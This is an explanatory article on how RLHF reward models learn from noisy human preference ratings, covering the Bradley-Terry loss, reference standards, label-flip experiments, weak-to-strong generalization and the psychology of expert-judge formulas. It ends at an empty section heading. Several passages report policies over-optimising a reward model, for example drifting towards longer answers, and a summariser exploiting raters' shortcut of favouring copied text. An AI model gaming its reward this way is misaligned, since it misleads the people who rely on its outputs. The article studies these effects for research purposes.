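# Reward models that outperform their human raters, and the judgments they lose

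## What reward models learn from raters, and what beating a rater means

A reward model is a machine-learning model that takes a prompt and an AI system's response and returns a number that predicts how much human raters would like the response. To train it, developers have raters read two responses to the same prompt and pick the better one, then fit the model to many thousands of these picks. The reward model then stands in for the raters while the developers train a language model to earn high scores from it. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

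Raters make mistakes, but a reward model pools the choices of many raters, so it can come closer to their joint verdict, or to an expert's, than a single rater can. However, a judgment that only a few raters make, or that matters in only a few cases, can disappear from the scores along with the mistakes, and the usual accuracy figures may not show the loss. How serious this is depends on what the model learns from a rater's choice and on what "beating a rater" means.

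### From a choice to a score

Most later descriptions of RLHF follow the pipeline in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), which a team at OpenAI used to build InstructGPT. About 40 contractors wrote example answers, and the team trained GPT-3 to imitate those answers. The contractors also ranked sets of four to nine responses to the same prompt. The team split each ranking into pairs and trained a reward model on the pairs, using about 33,000 prompts. Finally, the team trained the language model, called the policy in this role, to produce responses that the reward model scored highly. A penalty kept the policy from drifting too far from its starting point, because a policy trained too hard for a high score can get worse while its score keeps rising.

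In one comparison, a user writes, "My back is killing me after moving house, and I've got a kidney condition. What can I take?" Reply A recommends ibuprofen, gives a dose and says to take it with food. Reply B advises against ibuprofen because of the kidney condition, suggests paracetamol and tells the user to check with a pharmacist. Reply A would be good advice for most people, but it is wrong for this user. The NHS, Britain's health service, says most adults can use ibuprofen but lists a kidney condition among the reasons it may not be suitable.

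The reward model gives each reply a score, r(A) and r(B). A formula from 1952, the Bradley-Terry model, turns the two scores into the probability that a rater prefers A:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(r(B) − r(A)))

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) reports that this form is still the most widely used. Only the gap between the two replies' scores matters, so adding five points to both scores changes nothing. A score is not the probability that a reply is correct.

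Training adjusts the scores to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible. For each comparison the loss, which training tries to make small, is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the reply the rater chose:

loss = −log P(chosen reply preferred to rejected reply)

Suppose r(A) is 1.2 and r(B) is 0.2. The gap is 1, so the model predicts that a rater will pick A with probability 0.73. If the rater picks A, the loss is 0.31. If the rater picks B, the loss is 1.31, and training pushes the two scores closer together. Now suppose ten raters compare the replies, and seven choose A and three choose B. With a gap of 3, the model's prediction would be overconfident and the average loss would be 0.95. The average loss is lowest, at 0.61, when the gap is about 0.85, which corresponds to a predicted probability of 0.7. When each pair gets only one rating, the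 model has to infer the split from similar prompts.

So a well-fitted reward model reproduces how raters choose. Nothing in the loss refers to whether ibuprofen is safe.

### Predicting a rater and being right

With a gap of 0.85, the reward model ranks A above B every time. It will match a new rater from the same population 70% of the time, while two raters from that population will match each other only 58% of the time (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3). The model therefore predicts a rater's choice better than another rater does, by 12 percentage points, because it always prefers A, the answer that endorses ibuprofen for someone with a kidney condition.

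Predicting a rater's judgments is different from being more accurate than the rater. Showing that a model is more accurate requires a reference standard, a verdict against which to score both the model and the rater. Researchers use four kinds of standard, and beating the rater means something different under each.

The cheapest test uses held-out raters, people whose choices the developers kept out of training. Ouyang and colleagues split their labelers into five groups, trained reward models on four of them and tested on the remaining one. The models predicted 69.6% of the unseen raters' choices, against 72.4% for the raters they had trained on. The small drop is good evidence that the models had learned preferences common to the pool rather than the habits of particular people. If a model predicts an unseen rater's choices better than another rater can, that shows only that it captures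 the pool's preferences better. Raters who passed the same screening and read the same instructions are likely to have the same blind spots. In an earlier OpenAI paper, *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues called it "perilous" to evaluate a model with the same workforce that had trained it.

A panel majority replaces the single rater with a vote. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) scored AI judges, which are general language models prompted to grade or compare text, against the majority of 100 annotators on each item. With that many people, individual slips mostly cancel out, so a model that beats a single rater on this measure is closer to the collective verdict. But that verdict can still be wrong. *Design-Based Supervised Learning with Noisy Human Labels* (2026) acknowledges that its test on Wikipedia comments measured how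 well a method recovered a panel's reading of "personal attack", not whether that reading was correct.

Under a majority standard, a rater who steadily holds a minority view also counts as wrong on every item where the view matters, however good the reasons for it, while a model that has dropped the view counts as right. It can even be doubtful whether an item has one correct label. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) compared five commercial language models as judges of toxicity. The usual validation against a single label per item selected a judge that performed 34% worse than the one selected after allowing for several reasonable ratings.

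Using experts as the standard brings in knowledge that the rater pool may lack, and it can change the result. Jha (2026), in *Whose Gold?*, looked at 2,885 comparisons on which two crowdworkers agreed with each other and so did two screened experts. The crowd and the experts still chose opposite winners on 9.2% of them. Three AI judges all agreed more with the crowd than with the experts, by roughly four to seven percentage points, so a judge's score depends on which group supplies the labels. The expert standard is also fallible, since the two experts on an item gave different verdicts half the time across the full dataset.

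A model that agrees with an expert more often than a lay rater does has meaningfully outperformed the lay rater. This comparison can't show that the model is better than the expert, because the expert always agrees with himself. The expert's errors also distort the score, and *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) gives the arithmetic. If a model is right 95% of the time, and the expert accepts 90% of its right answers and 10% of its wrong ones, its measured accuracy is 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.05, or 86%. The expert's errors have lowered the score by nine points. An expert who tends to make the same mistakes as the model would raise the score instead.

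Another standard is a checkable outcome, such as whether a program passes its tests or a calculation is correct. When a reward model beats a rater by this standard, the model was right where the rater was wrong. Checking outcomes can also catch errors that more raters of the same kind would repeat. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that a labeler may reward a confident answer even when it is false. But many judgments can't be checked this way. One can look up whether ibuprofen is suitable for a person with a kidney condition, but not whether reply B was too alarming. Beating raters on arithmetic therefore doesn't show that a reward model can judge tact.

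### Why raters disagree

A seven-to-three split can have several causes, and the difference matters more than the size of the split.

Random errors are mistakes that raters make independently of one another. One of the ten raters skims the prompt and misses the word "kidney", and another clicks the wrong button. On a different day they would have chosen differently. These mistakes tend to cancel out as ratings accumulate.

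Shared error leads many raters to the same wrong answer. Perhaps the seven read the prompt carefully but didn't know that ibuprofen can harm the kidneys. That is plausible, since in a survey by the charity Kidney Care UK, around three quarters of people with chronic kidney disease had not known before their diagnosis that long-term or high-dose use of painkillers like ibuprofen could affect kidney function. More raters from the same population would only make the wrong answer look more certain.

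Ziegler and colleagues encountered what looks like a shared error when they trained a model to summarise articles and Reddit posts. Raters preferred its summaries to human-written ones 84% of the time for news articles and 96% for Reddit posts, even though the model mostly copied whole sentences. The researchers had told raters to penalise inaccuracy but not copying, and they suspected that some raters were checking for copied text as a quick test of accuracy. The reward model had apparently learned this shortcut.

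Considered disagreement is disagreement that remains when everyone has read the prompt and knows the facts. For example, a third reply, C, might warn against ibuprofen and refer the user to a pharmacist without naming another medicine. Some raters will prefer B because it helps at once. Others will prefer C because they think a chatbot should not suggest drugs to someone with a kidney condition. Neither group has made a mistake. A minority judgment is a verdict of this kind that fewer than half of the raters hold, and hold consistently. However, a rater who finds both replies acceptable still has to choose one, and that forced choice looks the same in the data as a firm preference.

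*From Ground Truth to Measurement* (Chew, Eckman and colleagues, 2026) models these differences statistically. It separates momentary lapses, item difficulty that affects every rater, stable tendencies of individual raters, and real differences in what raters think the right label is. The stable tendencies don't fit neatly into any of the three kinds, because a strict rater and a lenient one offset each other, while a workforce of strict raters shares an error.

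They tested the model on 500 language-inference items, where four annotators had judged whether one sentence follows from another and explained their labels. Two months later, the same annotators reviewed the pooled labels and explanations without knowing whose they were. This is about the most direct way to tell a mistake from a considered judgment, because annotators can reject their own mistakes on review. Departures from the consensus varied most between items, less between annotators and least between sessions. Items flagged as ambiguous had about nine times the odds of a departure, but this figure is somewhat circular because the researchers derived the flag partly from the annotation patterns themselves.

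Inconsistent raters can bias the data as well as add noise. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, found one person who had scored the same exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on three occasions. That person probably had no preference to measure. But in a second dataset, on how harmful prompts were, the less consistent raters gave harm ratings about 13 points lower than the more consistent ones, so averaging the two groups gives a more lenient result than the consistent raters' scores alone.

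The Bradley-Terry loss doesn't account for why raters disagree. If seven of ten raters prefer one answer to a question about kidneys, the model learns a reward gap of 0.85 whether the other three were careless, were the only ones who knew the subject, or had a different idea of what a chatbot should do.

### What the raters are there to do

Whether a lost judgment matters depends on why the developer asked for it. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three roles that raters can play, which pipelines often mix implicitly.

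Under the extension model, raters apply the designers' judgment to cases the designers have no time to decide themselves, and the designers may freely overrule a rater who differs from them. Coyne places InstructGPT here, since its developers wrote that they were aligning the system to their own preferences. Under the evidence model, a rater's choice is evidence about a fact, such as whether a dose is safe, or about a community's views, such as whether people would find a joke offensive. Under the authority model, raters act as a representative sample of the public and, like a small legislature, have some right to settle the matter. Their verdict therefore counts even if no correct answer exists.

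If raters extend the designers' judgment, losing the votes of the three raters who preferred B to A matters only if the designers would have agreed with them. On the kidney question, they surely would have. But if the three had only disliked A's breezy tone, and the designers had wanted that tone, nothing of value would have been lost.

If raters supply evidence about a fact, the three were right, and it doesn't matter that they were outnumbered. The usual defence of majority voting on facts is that many judges, each more likely right than wrong, will together find the truth. This fails when most of them lack the one fact that decides the case. If the three had been careless, removing their influence would have helped. But if raters supply evidence about a community's views, the 30% is itself the finding, so a label that records only "A won" is wrong even though no rater made a mistake.

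Authority doesn't suit the kidney question at all, since a vote can't make ibuprofen safe, but it suits the choice between B and C better. Raters who lose that vote have not necessarily been wronged, because majority rule is an ordinary way to settle disputes, particularly among people who can expect to win on other occasions. They have a much stronger complaint if they lose every time, or if the developer removed them from the pool for disagreeing. Coyne calls the failure to consider minority preferences when ethics requires it "majoritarian collapse", and traces it partly to developers who treat raters as extensions of themselves on questions where the raters should have had their own say.

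A rater's role also limits which reference standard makes sense. Agreement with the designers' labels is a fair test of raters who are meant to extend the designers' judgment. Agreement among raters is a reasonable check when they are reporting a fact, but a poor one when they are supposed to represent a divided public. Developers seldom tell raters which role they have. OpenAI asked InstructGPT's raters to make sure that outputs were "helpful, truthful, and harmless", which left them to guess whether to answer for the company, for the public or from personal knowledge. Coyne proposes splitting the task by quality, with a separate pipeline for each, but concedes that this takes more computation and leaves open how to weigh the results against each other. The back-pain prompt would need at least two pipelines, one for whether ibuprofen is safe with a kidney condition and one for how cautious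 a chatbot ought to be.

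## How training on noisy ratings removes the noise

Of the reasons for a seven-to-three split, random error is the one that training can undo, because independent mistakes tend to cancel out.

### What random flips do to the scores

Suppose attentive raters prefer reply A to reply B with probability p, and each rating then flips to the other reply with probability e. A rating in favour of A can arise in two ways. Either the rater prefers A and no flip occurs, which has probability p(1 − e), or the rater prefers B and the rating flips, which has probability (1 − p)e. Adding the two gives:

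observed preference for A = p(1 − e) + (1 − p)e = e + (1 − 2e)p

Subtracting one half from both sides shows what happens to the majority:

observed preference for A − ½ = (1 − 2e)(p − ½)

As long as e is below one half, 1 − 2e is positive, so the reply that most attentive raters prefer still wins most of the noisy ratings, though by a smaller margin. At e = ½ the ratings are random, and above ½ the model learns to prefer the wrong reply.

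Flipped ratings do shrink the gaps between scores, though. If 90% of attentive raters prefer A, the Bradley-Terry gap is 2.2 points. With 20% of ratings flipped, the observed preference is 74% and the gap falls to 1.05. Large gaps shrink the most. With 30% flipped, preferences of 90% and 99% become 66% and just under 70%, so gaps of 2.2 and 4.6 points fall to 0.66 and 0.83. The replies stay in the same order, but an outrageous reply now scores only slightly below a mediocre one.

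At that flip rate, even a pair on which every attentive rater agrees produces a seven-to-three split, just as considered disagreement can.

How much the shrinkage matters depends on what the scores are for. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, point out that a reward model used to pick the best of several responses only has to put them in the right order. Policy training usually subtracts a penalty from the score, so the size of the gaps between scores matters too.

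Noise also increases the number of ratings needed. When a fraction e of the ratings are flipped, the lead shrinks to 1 − 2e times its original size while the scatter in the ratings stays about the same. A close comparison therefore needs roughly 1/(1 − 2e)² times as many ratings, which is about six times as many when 30% are flipped and 25 times as many when 40% are.

### A vote among raters who never saw the same item

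The simplest way to use extra ratings is to take a vote. If each rater is right 70% of the time and their errors are independent, a majority of three is right when all three are right or exactly two are:

0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.343 + 0.441 = 0.784

The same calculation gives about 84% for five raters and 92% for eleven.

Developers rarely pay for eleven ratings of one pair. Sun and colleagues write that in a typical preference dataset, each response appears in only one comparison. They contrast this with a public leaderboard that ranked 130 chatbots from 1.7 million comparisons, more than 26,000 per chatbot on average. That is enough data to estimate each chatbot's score separately, but one comparison is too little to do the same for a response, and a response nobody had rated would have no score.

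A reward model avoids this by computing every score from features of the text, using the same parameters each time. Suppose, for example, that a model has a single parameter, w, which it adds to the score of any reply that takes account of a medical condition the user mentioned. Eleven raters each see a different pair of replies, one that takes account of the condition and one that ignores it. The conditions include kidney disease, a nut allergy and pregnancy. Eight raters choose the reply that takes account of the condition, and three choose the other by mistake.

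The model gives the heedful reply the same probability of winning in all eleven pairs, s = 1/(1 + exp(−w)). In training, each of the eight ratings that favor the heedful reply raises w in proportion to 1 − s, and each of the three that favor the other reply lowers it in proportion to s. These effects balance when 8(1 − s) = 3s, which makes s equal to 8/11 and w about 0.98. The model therefore learns the majority preference, even though no two raters judged the same pair. It will also prefer the heedful reply in a twelfth pair about a condition that did not appear in the first eleven.

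A real reward model has millions or billions of parameters, and rating one text affects the score of every text that the network represents similarly. Sun and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, the differences between such a network's scores converge on the true differences as comparisons accumulate.

Their conditions are strict. Every response must have one fixed true value for its prompt, and the raters' departures from that value must be independent draws from a single distribution. There must be many comparisons, and the true value must be a smooth function of the features that the network receives. If those features don't show that the user has a kidney condition, the network can't tell the kidney pairs from other pairs about back pain, and the votes of raters who simply like ibuprofen outweigh the votes of those who noticed the problem. More data of the same kind won't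 fix that. Because each response is assumed to have one true value, even considered disagreement among raters counts as noise.

### Experiments that flip labels on purpose

Researchers can test the flip formula by corrupting a dataset. In *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024) took four public preference datasets and swapped the chosen and rejected responses in a growing share of randomly selected pairs. They then trained reward models of 350 million to 7 billion parameters on the altered datasets. They report that performance "remains unaffected by label flipping until 30-40% of labels are flipped".

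In the paper's own results, accuracy falls slowly on most datasets as more labels are flipped, but badly on a few. With 30% of labels flipped, 13 of the 16 combinations of model and dataset kept at least 90% of their best accuracy, but the worst kept only 79%. For a model whose best accuracy is 70%, keeping 79% of it would mean scoring about 55%, only five points above random guessing on a two-way choice. Keeping 95% would leave it at 66.5%, which is a real but tolerable loss.

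The original labels also contained errors. If a quarter of them were wrong at random, flipping a random 30% of all the labels would raise the share that are wrong to only 40%, because some flips would correct existing errors.

Shen and colleagues also found that the models' predicted probabilities moved towards 0.5 as the flip rate rose, as the formula implies, while the predicted winner mostly stayed the same. On one dataset this improved calibration, the match between predicted probabilities and actual frequencies. The average mismatch fell from 0.18 to 0.09 when 30% of the labels were flipped, apparently because the model trained on the original labels had been overconfident.

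The training loss also matters. Sun and colleagues used a strong existing reward model as a simulated rater and varied its error rate from 5% to 38%. They measured how much a newly trained reward model improved results when it picked the best of 500 responses. When fewer than 10% of labels were wrong, Bradley-Terry models did better than an ordinary classifier, which predicts separately for each response whether it will win. As errors became more common, the Bradley-Terry models got worse faster, and the classifier overtook them.

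Noisy ratings can damage a reward model in ways that its accuracy on pairs doesn't show and that appear only when a developer selects hard for high scores. *AlpacaFarm* (Dubois, Li and colleagues, 2023) simulates human raters with 13 prompted language models and flips 25% of their choices. The researchers trained reward models with and without the flips and used each one to pick the highest-scoring of n responses. As n grew, the chosen responses kept getting better without flips, but with flips they improved up to a point and then got worse, which is over-optimisation. Of the flip rates the researchers tried (0%, 17.5%, 25% and 35%), 25% was the lowest at which this happened.

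This is consistent with the formula, which describes the average over unlimited data. Dubois and colleagues had comparisons on 10,000 instructions. With a finite dataset, some noise always remains, so the reward model scores some responses too high and others too low. These errors seldom change the winner of a random pair. But the top scorer among a thousand responses is likely to be one that the reward model overrates, and noisier training labels make it overrate some responses by more.

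Training on noisy choices also produced a worse policy than training on consistent ones. When human raters compared policies with a fixed reference model, the starting model won 44% of the time. A policy trained on the simulator's noisy choices won 43%, so training brought no measurable improvement. A policy trained on the choices of one consistent GPT-4 prompt won 50%. The two sets of simulated raters differed in more than the flipped choices, so noise may not explain the whole difference.

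### Chess players and the wisdom of their crowd

The strongest demonstration that a model can surpass everyone it learned from comes from chess. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained small language models to predict the next move in human games on Lichess. One model saw only games by players rated up to 1000, another up to 1300 and a third up to 1500. The models received only the written moves and the result of each game, without the ratings or the rules. Playing against the chess engine Stockfish, the 1000 and 1300 models both reached a rating of around 1500, but the 1500 model did not exceed the players in its data.

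Zhang and colleagues show why a model can't outperform all the players it learned from just by copying them. A perfect imitator makes each move as often as the players do, so its expected result is the average of theirs, which can't be higher than the best player's. The gain comes from a low sampling temperature, a setting that controls how strongly the model favors its most probable move. At a temperature near zero, the model always makes the most popular move, which amounts to a majority vote. If nine weak players make different blunders but otherwise choose the same good move, the good move wins the vote. The same reasoning applies to a single player who errs at random, so it is relevant to the older finding that statistical models of expert judges can outperform the experts.

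When a reward model picks the higher-scoring reply, it is predicting which reply most raters would choose. This is why it can predict a new rater's choice better than another rater can.

The improvement in chess came mostly from a small number of positions. Lowering the temperature raised the 1000 model's estimated chance of winning by about 2 percentage points per move on average, and by more than 5 points in some positions. The vote helped most in positions where individual players tended to blunder.

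The 1500 model may have failed because 1500-rated players tend to share the same weaknesses. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a 1000-rated player resembles a 1500-rated player who makes random mistakes, while a 1500-rated player is not simply a noisier version of a 2000-rated one. The players' moves in common positions also became less varied as the rating cap rose, which fits this explanation. However, the researchers didn't vary the diversity of the data while holding skill constant, so the explanation is plausible but unproven. They also stress that the effect removes errors and gives no evidence of ideas the players could not have had.

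A follow-up by Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (2025), shows how much voting can improve accuracy when errors are independent. They invented a world of fictional people and places and generated texts by simulated experts, each of whom knew only 20% of the facts and had random false beliefs about the rest. A model trained on texts from 100 such experts answered more than 80% of questions correctly.

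This result doesn't apply to preference data. A question about a fictional person's birthplace has many possible wrong answers, so false beliefs are spread among them, and the right answer can win with 20 votes out of 100. A comparison has only two options, so every mistaken rater votes for the same wrong reply. If raters are right only 40% of the time on some kind of pair, a majority of eleven will be right about 25% of the time.

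### Errors that raters share

Groups of raters with the same average accuracy can therefore produce majority votes of very different accuracy. In the earlier calculation, every rater had a 70% chance of being right on every item. Suppose instead that raters are right 80% of the time on four items in five, and 30% of the time on the fifth, because most of them don't know that ibuprofen can harm the kidneys. Their average accuracy is still 70%, but a majority vote of eleven now gets 81% of items right instead of 92%, and with unlimited raters it would get 80%. On the items with the shared mistake, voting lowers accuracy from 30% for a single rater to 8% for the panel of eleven. This drop isn't visible in the overall accuracy, which rises from 70% to 81%.

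Abreu and colleagues note that real non-experts often share misconceptions, and they tested one way a model might overcome this. They gave each simulated expert particular areas of knowledge and varied how closely the experts kept to those areas when writing. When experts wrote mostly about what they knew, the model could outperform all of them, because the texts on any topic came mainly from experts who understood it. The internet may work a little like this, since lawyers write more about law than other people do. But a rating pipeline that sends each comparison to whoever is free gives the pharmacist in the pool no more of the kidney questions than anyone else.

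Ye, Laidlaw and Steinhardt (2025), in *Iterative Label Refinement Matters More than Preference Optimization under Weak Supervision*, studied supervisors whose mistakes come from faulty reasoning and bias instead of random slips. They used small language models as the unreliable supervisors and trained larger models on the small models' answers to maths, database and general questions. In all four pairings the larger model outperformed the smaller one, but it also copied mistakes and did much worse than the same model trained on correct answers.

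The small models then compared pairs of the larger model's answers, and Ye and colleagues trained the larger model further on these comparisons. This improved the model little or not at all, and sometimes made it worse. Comparisons from a checker that always picked the correct answer did help, so the problem was the small models' feedback. With a weak penalty for departing from its starting point, the model over-optimised against the faulty comparisons. A strong penalty prevented that, but also stopped the model from unlearning the mistakes it had copied. The researchers used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the policy on comparisons without a separate reward model, and they caution that their findings may not hold for pipelines that have one.

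Ye and colleagues repeated the study with people under time limits. Recruits had one to two minutes to write an answer and 30 to 60 seconds to compare two. Some of the writing was poor. Asked to explain a random forest, a machine-learning method, one person described an unmapped forest in nature, and another worker later chose the model's correct explanation over it. Training on the hurried comparisons improved the model at first, then progress levelled off. This pattern was closest to the simulations with bad example answers and good comparisons, so Ye and colleagues concluded that judging these answers had stayed fairly easy even under time pressure. The study's evidence that learned errors stop preference training from working therefore comes from the small models, since the human raters, though rushed, were not systematically wrong on these questions.

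Reward models do learn some tendencies that human raters share. Dubois and colleagues found that their raters chose the longer of two responses 62% of the time, and a response containing a list 69% of the time. When a reward model picked the best of 16 responses, the average length rose from 278 characters to 570. The preference for length is not necessarily an error, since longer answers may often be better, but if it is one, pooling the ratings did not remove it.

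### When a student surpasses a single flawed teacher

A model can also improve on its labels without any crowd to average over. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, asked what happens when humans have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. As a stand-in, the OpenAI team had a weak model label data and trained a much stronger one on the labels. To score the outcome they used the "performance gap recovered":

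(student's accuracy − teacher's accuracy) / (strong model's accuracy with correct labels − teacher's accuracy)

If the teacher scores 60%, the student 70%, and the strong model would have reached 80% with correct labels, the student has recovered half the gap.

Strong models trained on a weaker model's labels almost always outperformed the weaker model. On 22 language benchmarks, GPT-4 trained on labels from a GPT-2-level model typically recovered about half the gap between that model's performance and GPT-4's when trained on correct labels. Voting can't explain the improvement, because a single model supplied the labels. Burns and colleagues think the strong model already understood the tasks from pretraining, and the weak labels only had to indicate which task to perform.

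Recovery was lowest on reward modelling, the test most relevant here. The team used the weak model to label comparisons from the dataset behind ChatGPT's reward models, then scored the student trained on those labels against the original human choices. The student usually recovered about 10% of the gap and almost never more than 20%. On the language benchmarks, a change to the loss that gave more weight to the student's own confident predictions raised recovery from about 25% to nearly 80% when teacher and student differed most in size. No remedy came close to that on reward modelling. Training in stages through models of intermediate size helped with chess puzzles but made no difference on this task. Perhaps pretraining teaches a model less about what one company's raters will prefer than about grammar or sentiment, which would leave less for the weak labels to draw out.

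The students also imitated their teachers' mistakes. They agreed with the teacher more often than the teacher was right, which is possible only if they agreed on some wrong answers. When the student was far stronger than the teacher, its true accuracy on the reward-modelling task often rose early in training and then fell before the first pass through the data was complete. Burns and colleagues observe that a student that fit unlimited data exactly would copy its teacher perfectly and recover none of the gap. More data helps a model overcome random flips, but it also leads the student to reproduce its teacher's consistent mistakes more closely.

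Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, give a formula for the gain. They measure error as the average squared difference between two sets of predictions, and they call the difference that remains between student and teacher after training the misfit. Their theorem is:

student's error ≤ teacher's error − misfit

If the teacher's error is 0.30 and the trained student still differs from the teacher by 0.10, the student's error is at most 0.20.

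The proof is geometric. The student can produce only certain functions, and training picks the one closest to the teacher's labels. Suppose the set of these functions is convex, so that any blend of two members is also a member, and suppose the truth lies inside it. Then the lines from the student to the teacher and to the truth meet at a right angle or wider. By Pythagoras, the squared distance from teacher to truth is at least the sum of the other two squared distances, as the theorem states.

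The result explains why training removes some rating errors and keeps others. Random flips follow no pattern that the student can represent from limited data, so the student doesn't reproduce them and they become part of the misfit. A consistent rule such as "longer is better" is easy to represent, so the student reproduces it exactly. The misfit is then zero, and so is the guaranteed gain. The summarisation raters who seemed to treat copied text as a sign of accuracy were following such a rule.

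The gain matched the misfit almost exactly in simulations, but less closely on real data. In predicting how readily molecules dissolve in fat, the best student had an error of 1.07, above the idealised formula's upper limit of 0.90.

The original theorem covers numerical predictions with squared error, while a reward model learns from choices. *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss* (Mulgund and Pabbaraju, 2025) extends the theorem to classification with the kind of loss that reward models use. It also relaxes the convexity condition by blending several strong models, which adds an error term that vanishes as the number of models grows. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition* (2025) obtains a similar link between disagreement and gain without requiring a convex set. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong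 Generalization* (2025) shows that a student needs a reasonably accurate and well-calibrated teacher, and that it should not train for too long on the teacher's labels.

All of this assumes that the student starts out as the better model. Charikar and colleagues also swapped the roles, so that a model with a poor representation of the data learned from one with a good representation. The misfit, which is how much the student disagrees with its teacher, then matched the accuracy the student had lost. So without an outside check, we can't tell whether a reward model or its raters are right from how much they disagree.

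## Earlier evidence from statistical models of expert judges

From the 1960s on, psychologists fitted simple formulas to experts' past judgments, then scored both the formulas and the experts against real outcomes, such as students' grades or company bankruptcies. The formula often predicted better than the expert it imitated, even though nobody had used any outcomes to build it. Psychologists call this judgmental bootstrapping.

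A formula can also imitate experts closely and still predict badly. *Judgmental Bootstrapping* (Armstrong, 2001) describes a 1917 study in which Hughes had experts rate 500 ears of corn to predict the size of the crop. The experts largely agreed with one another, and a formula fitted to their ratings matched them closely, but the formula's predictions correlated only weakly with the actual yield. The experts had put too much weight on the length of the ear, much as raters of AI responses may put too much weight on the length of an answer.

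### Twenty-nine clinicians and their formulas

The best-known test is in *Man versus Model of Man*, where Goldberg (1970) reanalysed the judgments of 29 clinical psychologists on 861 psychiatric patients. Hospitals and clinics had already diagnosed each patient as either psychotic or neurotic. The psychologists saw only each patient's 11 scores on the MMPI, a personality questionnaire, and rated how psychotic the patient seemed. For each psychologist, Goldberg fitted a weighted sum of the 11 scores to match that psychologist's ratings as closely as possible, without using the diagnoses.

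He then measured how well the ratings and the formulas correlated with the diagnoses, where 1 is a perfect correlation and 0 is none. The average psychologist scored 0.28 and the average formula 0.31. The gain was small, but the formula scored higher than the psychologist it modeled in 25 of the 29 cases, and in the other four it scored lower by about 0.01 or less. When Goldberg fitted the formulas to a seventh of the patients and tested them on the rest, they still scored higher than the psychologists 79% of the time.

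His explanation was that people are inconsistent. A psychologist who is bored or tired may rate the same profile differently on different days, while a formula always gives it the same score.

Averaging the psychologists' ratings worked better than modelling each psychologist separately. The mean of all 29 ratings scored 0.35, and a formula fitted to that mean scored only 0.33. Averaging had already removed most of the inconsistency, so the formula could remove little more, and it failed to capture something the panel had got right.

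### The lens model equation

An equation from 1964 separates what the formula gains from what it loses. It belongs to the "lens model" of judgment, in which a person sees an outcome only through a set of cues, such as the 11 test scores:

ra = G·Re·Rs + C·√(1 − Re²)·√(1 − Rs²)

Every term is a correlation:

- ra is the expert's accuracy, the correlation between the judgments and the outcomes.
- Re is how predictable the outcome is, the correlation between the outcomes and the best possible weighted sum of the cues.
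- Rs is how closely a weighted sum of the cues reproduces the expert's judgments. Researchers usually call it consistency.
- G is how well the expert's weights suit the task, the correlation between the predictions of the formula fitted to the expert and those of the formula fitted to the outcomes.
- C is the correlation between two sets of leftovers, the part of the outcomes that the outcome formula misses and the part of the judgments that the expert's formula misses.

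The expert's formula scores G·Re, so the first term of the equation is the formula's score reduced by the expert's inconsistency. The second term is the valid judgment that the formula leaves out. C is above zero when the expert uses good information that isn't among the cues, or combines the cues in a valid way that a weighted sum can't express.

Suppose Re is 0.70, G is 0.90 and Rs is 0.75. The formula scores 0.90 × 0.70, or 0.63. If C is 0.1, the expert scores 0.47 + 0.05, or about 0.52, so the formula predicts better. If C is 0.4, the expert scores 0.47 + 0.19, or about 0.66, and replacing the expert with the formula makes the predictions worse. The two scores are equal when C is about 0.33.

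Rs is 0.75 for both experts, so the formula leaves 44% of the variance in each expert's judgments unexplained (1 − 0.75²). That 44% is nearly all noise for one expert but contains real skill for the other. We can tell which is which only by comparing their judgments with outcomes.

The C an expert needs to match the formula also depends on how consistent the expert is. If Rs rises to 0.95 and the other numbers stay the same, a C of only 0.14 is enough. This explains the panel's result. On Goldberg's figures, the typical psychologist needed a C of about 0.13 but had 0.08. The panel average was more consistent, so it needed only about 0.09, and it had 0.13. Averaging had cancelled individual slips and kept some valid judgments that the weighted sum could not represent.

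### What the experts contributed

If a formula improves on an expert by applying the expert's own policy more steadily, the expert's weights ought to matter. In 1979 Dawes, in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, reported a test of this. He and a colleague, Corrigan, had generated 10,000 formulas for each of several tasks with weights chosen at random. They fixed only the direction of each cue, so that a higher test score, for example, always counted in an applicant's favour. They also tried giving every cue the same weight. The figures are average correlations with the outcome:

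| Task | Judge | Formula fitted to judge | Random weights | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 |
| Graduate grades, Illinois judges | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| Graduate grades, Oregon judges | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| Later faculty ratings of students | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 |
| Value of ellipses, an artificial task | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.97 |

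The fitted formula beat the judge in every row. But random weights did about as well as the judge's weights, and equal weights did better than either. So the experts had supplied the choice of cues and the knowledge of whether each one raised or lowered the prediction, rather than a subtle policy for the formulas to distill.

Dawes concluded that people are good at picking out and coding information but bad at combining it. He cites a study in which doctors coded features of biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease and then rated the overall severity. The overall ratings did not predict how long the patients lived, but a regression on the features the doctors had coded did.

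The way the modeller represents the cues also affects whether a formula beats the judge. Libby asked 43 bank loan officers to predict which of 60 firms would go bankrupt, using five financial ratios. Libby found that 77% of the officers beat the formulas fitted to their own judgments, an apparent exception to the usual pattern. But some of the ratios had very lopsided distributions, and when Goldberg rescaled them and reanalysed the same judgments, 72% of the formulas beat the officers.

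### How large and how general the gain is

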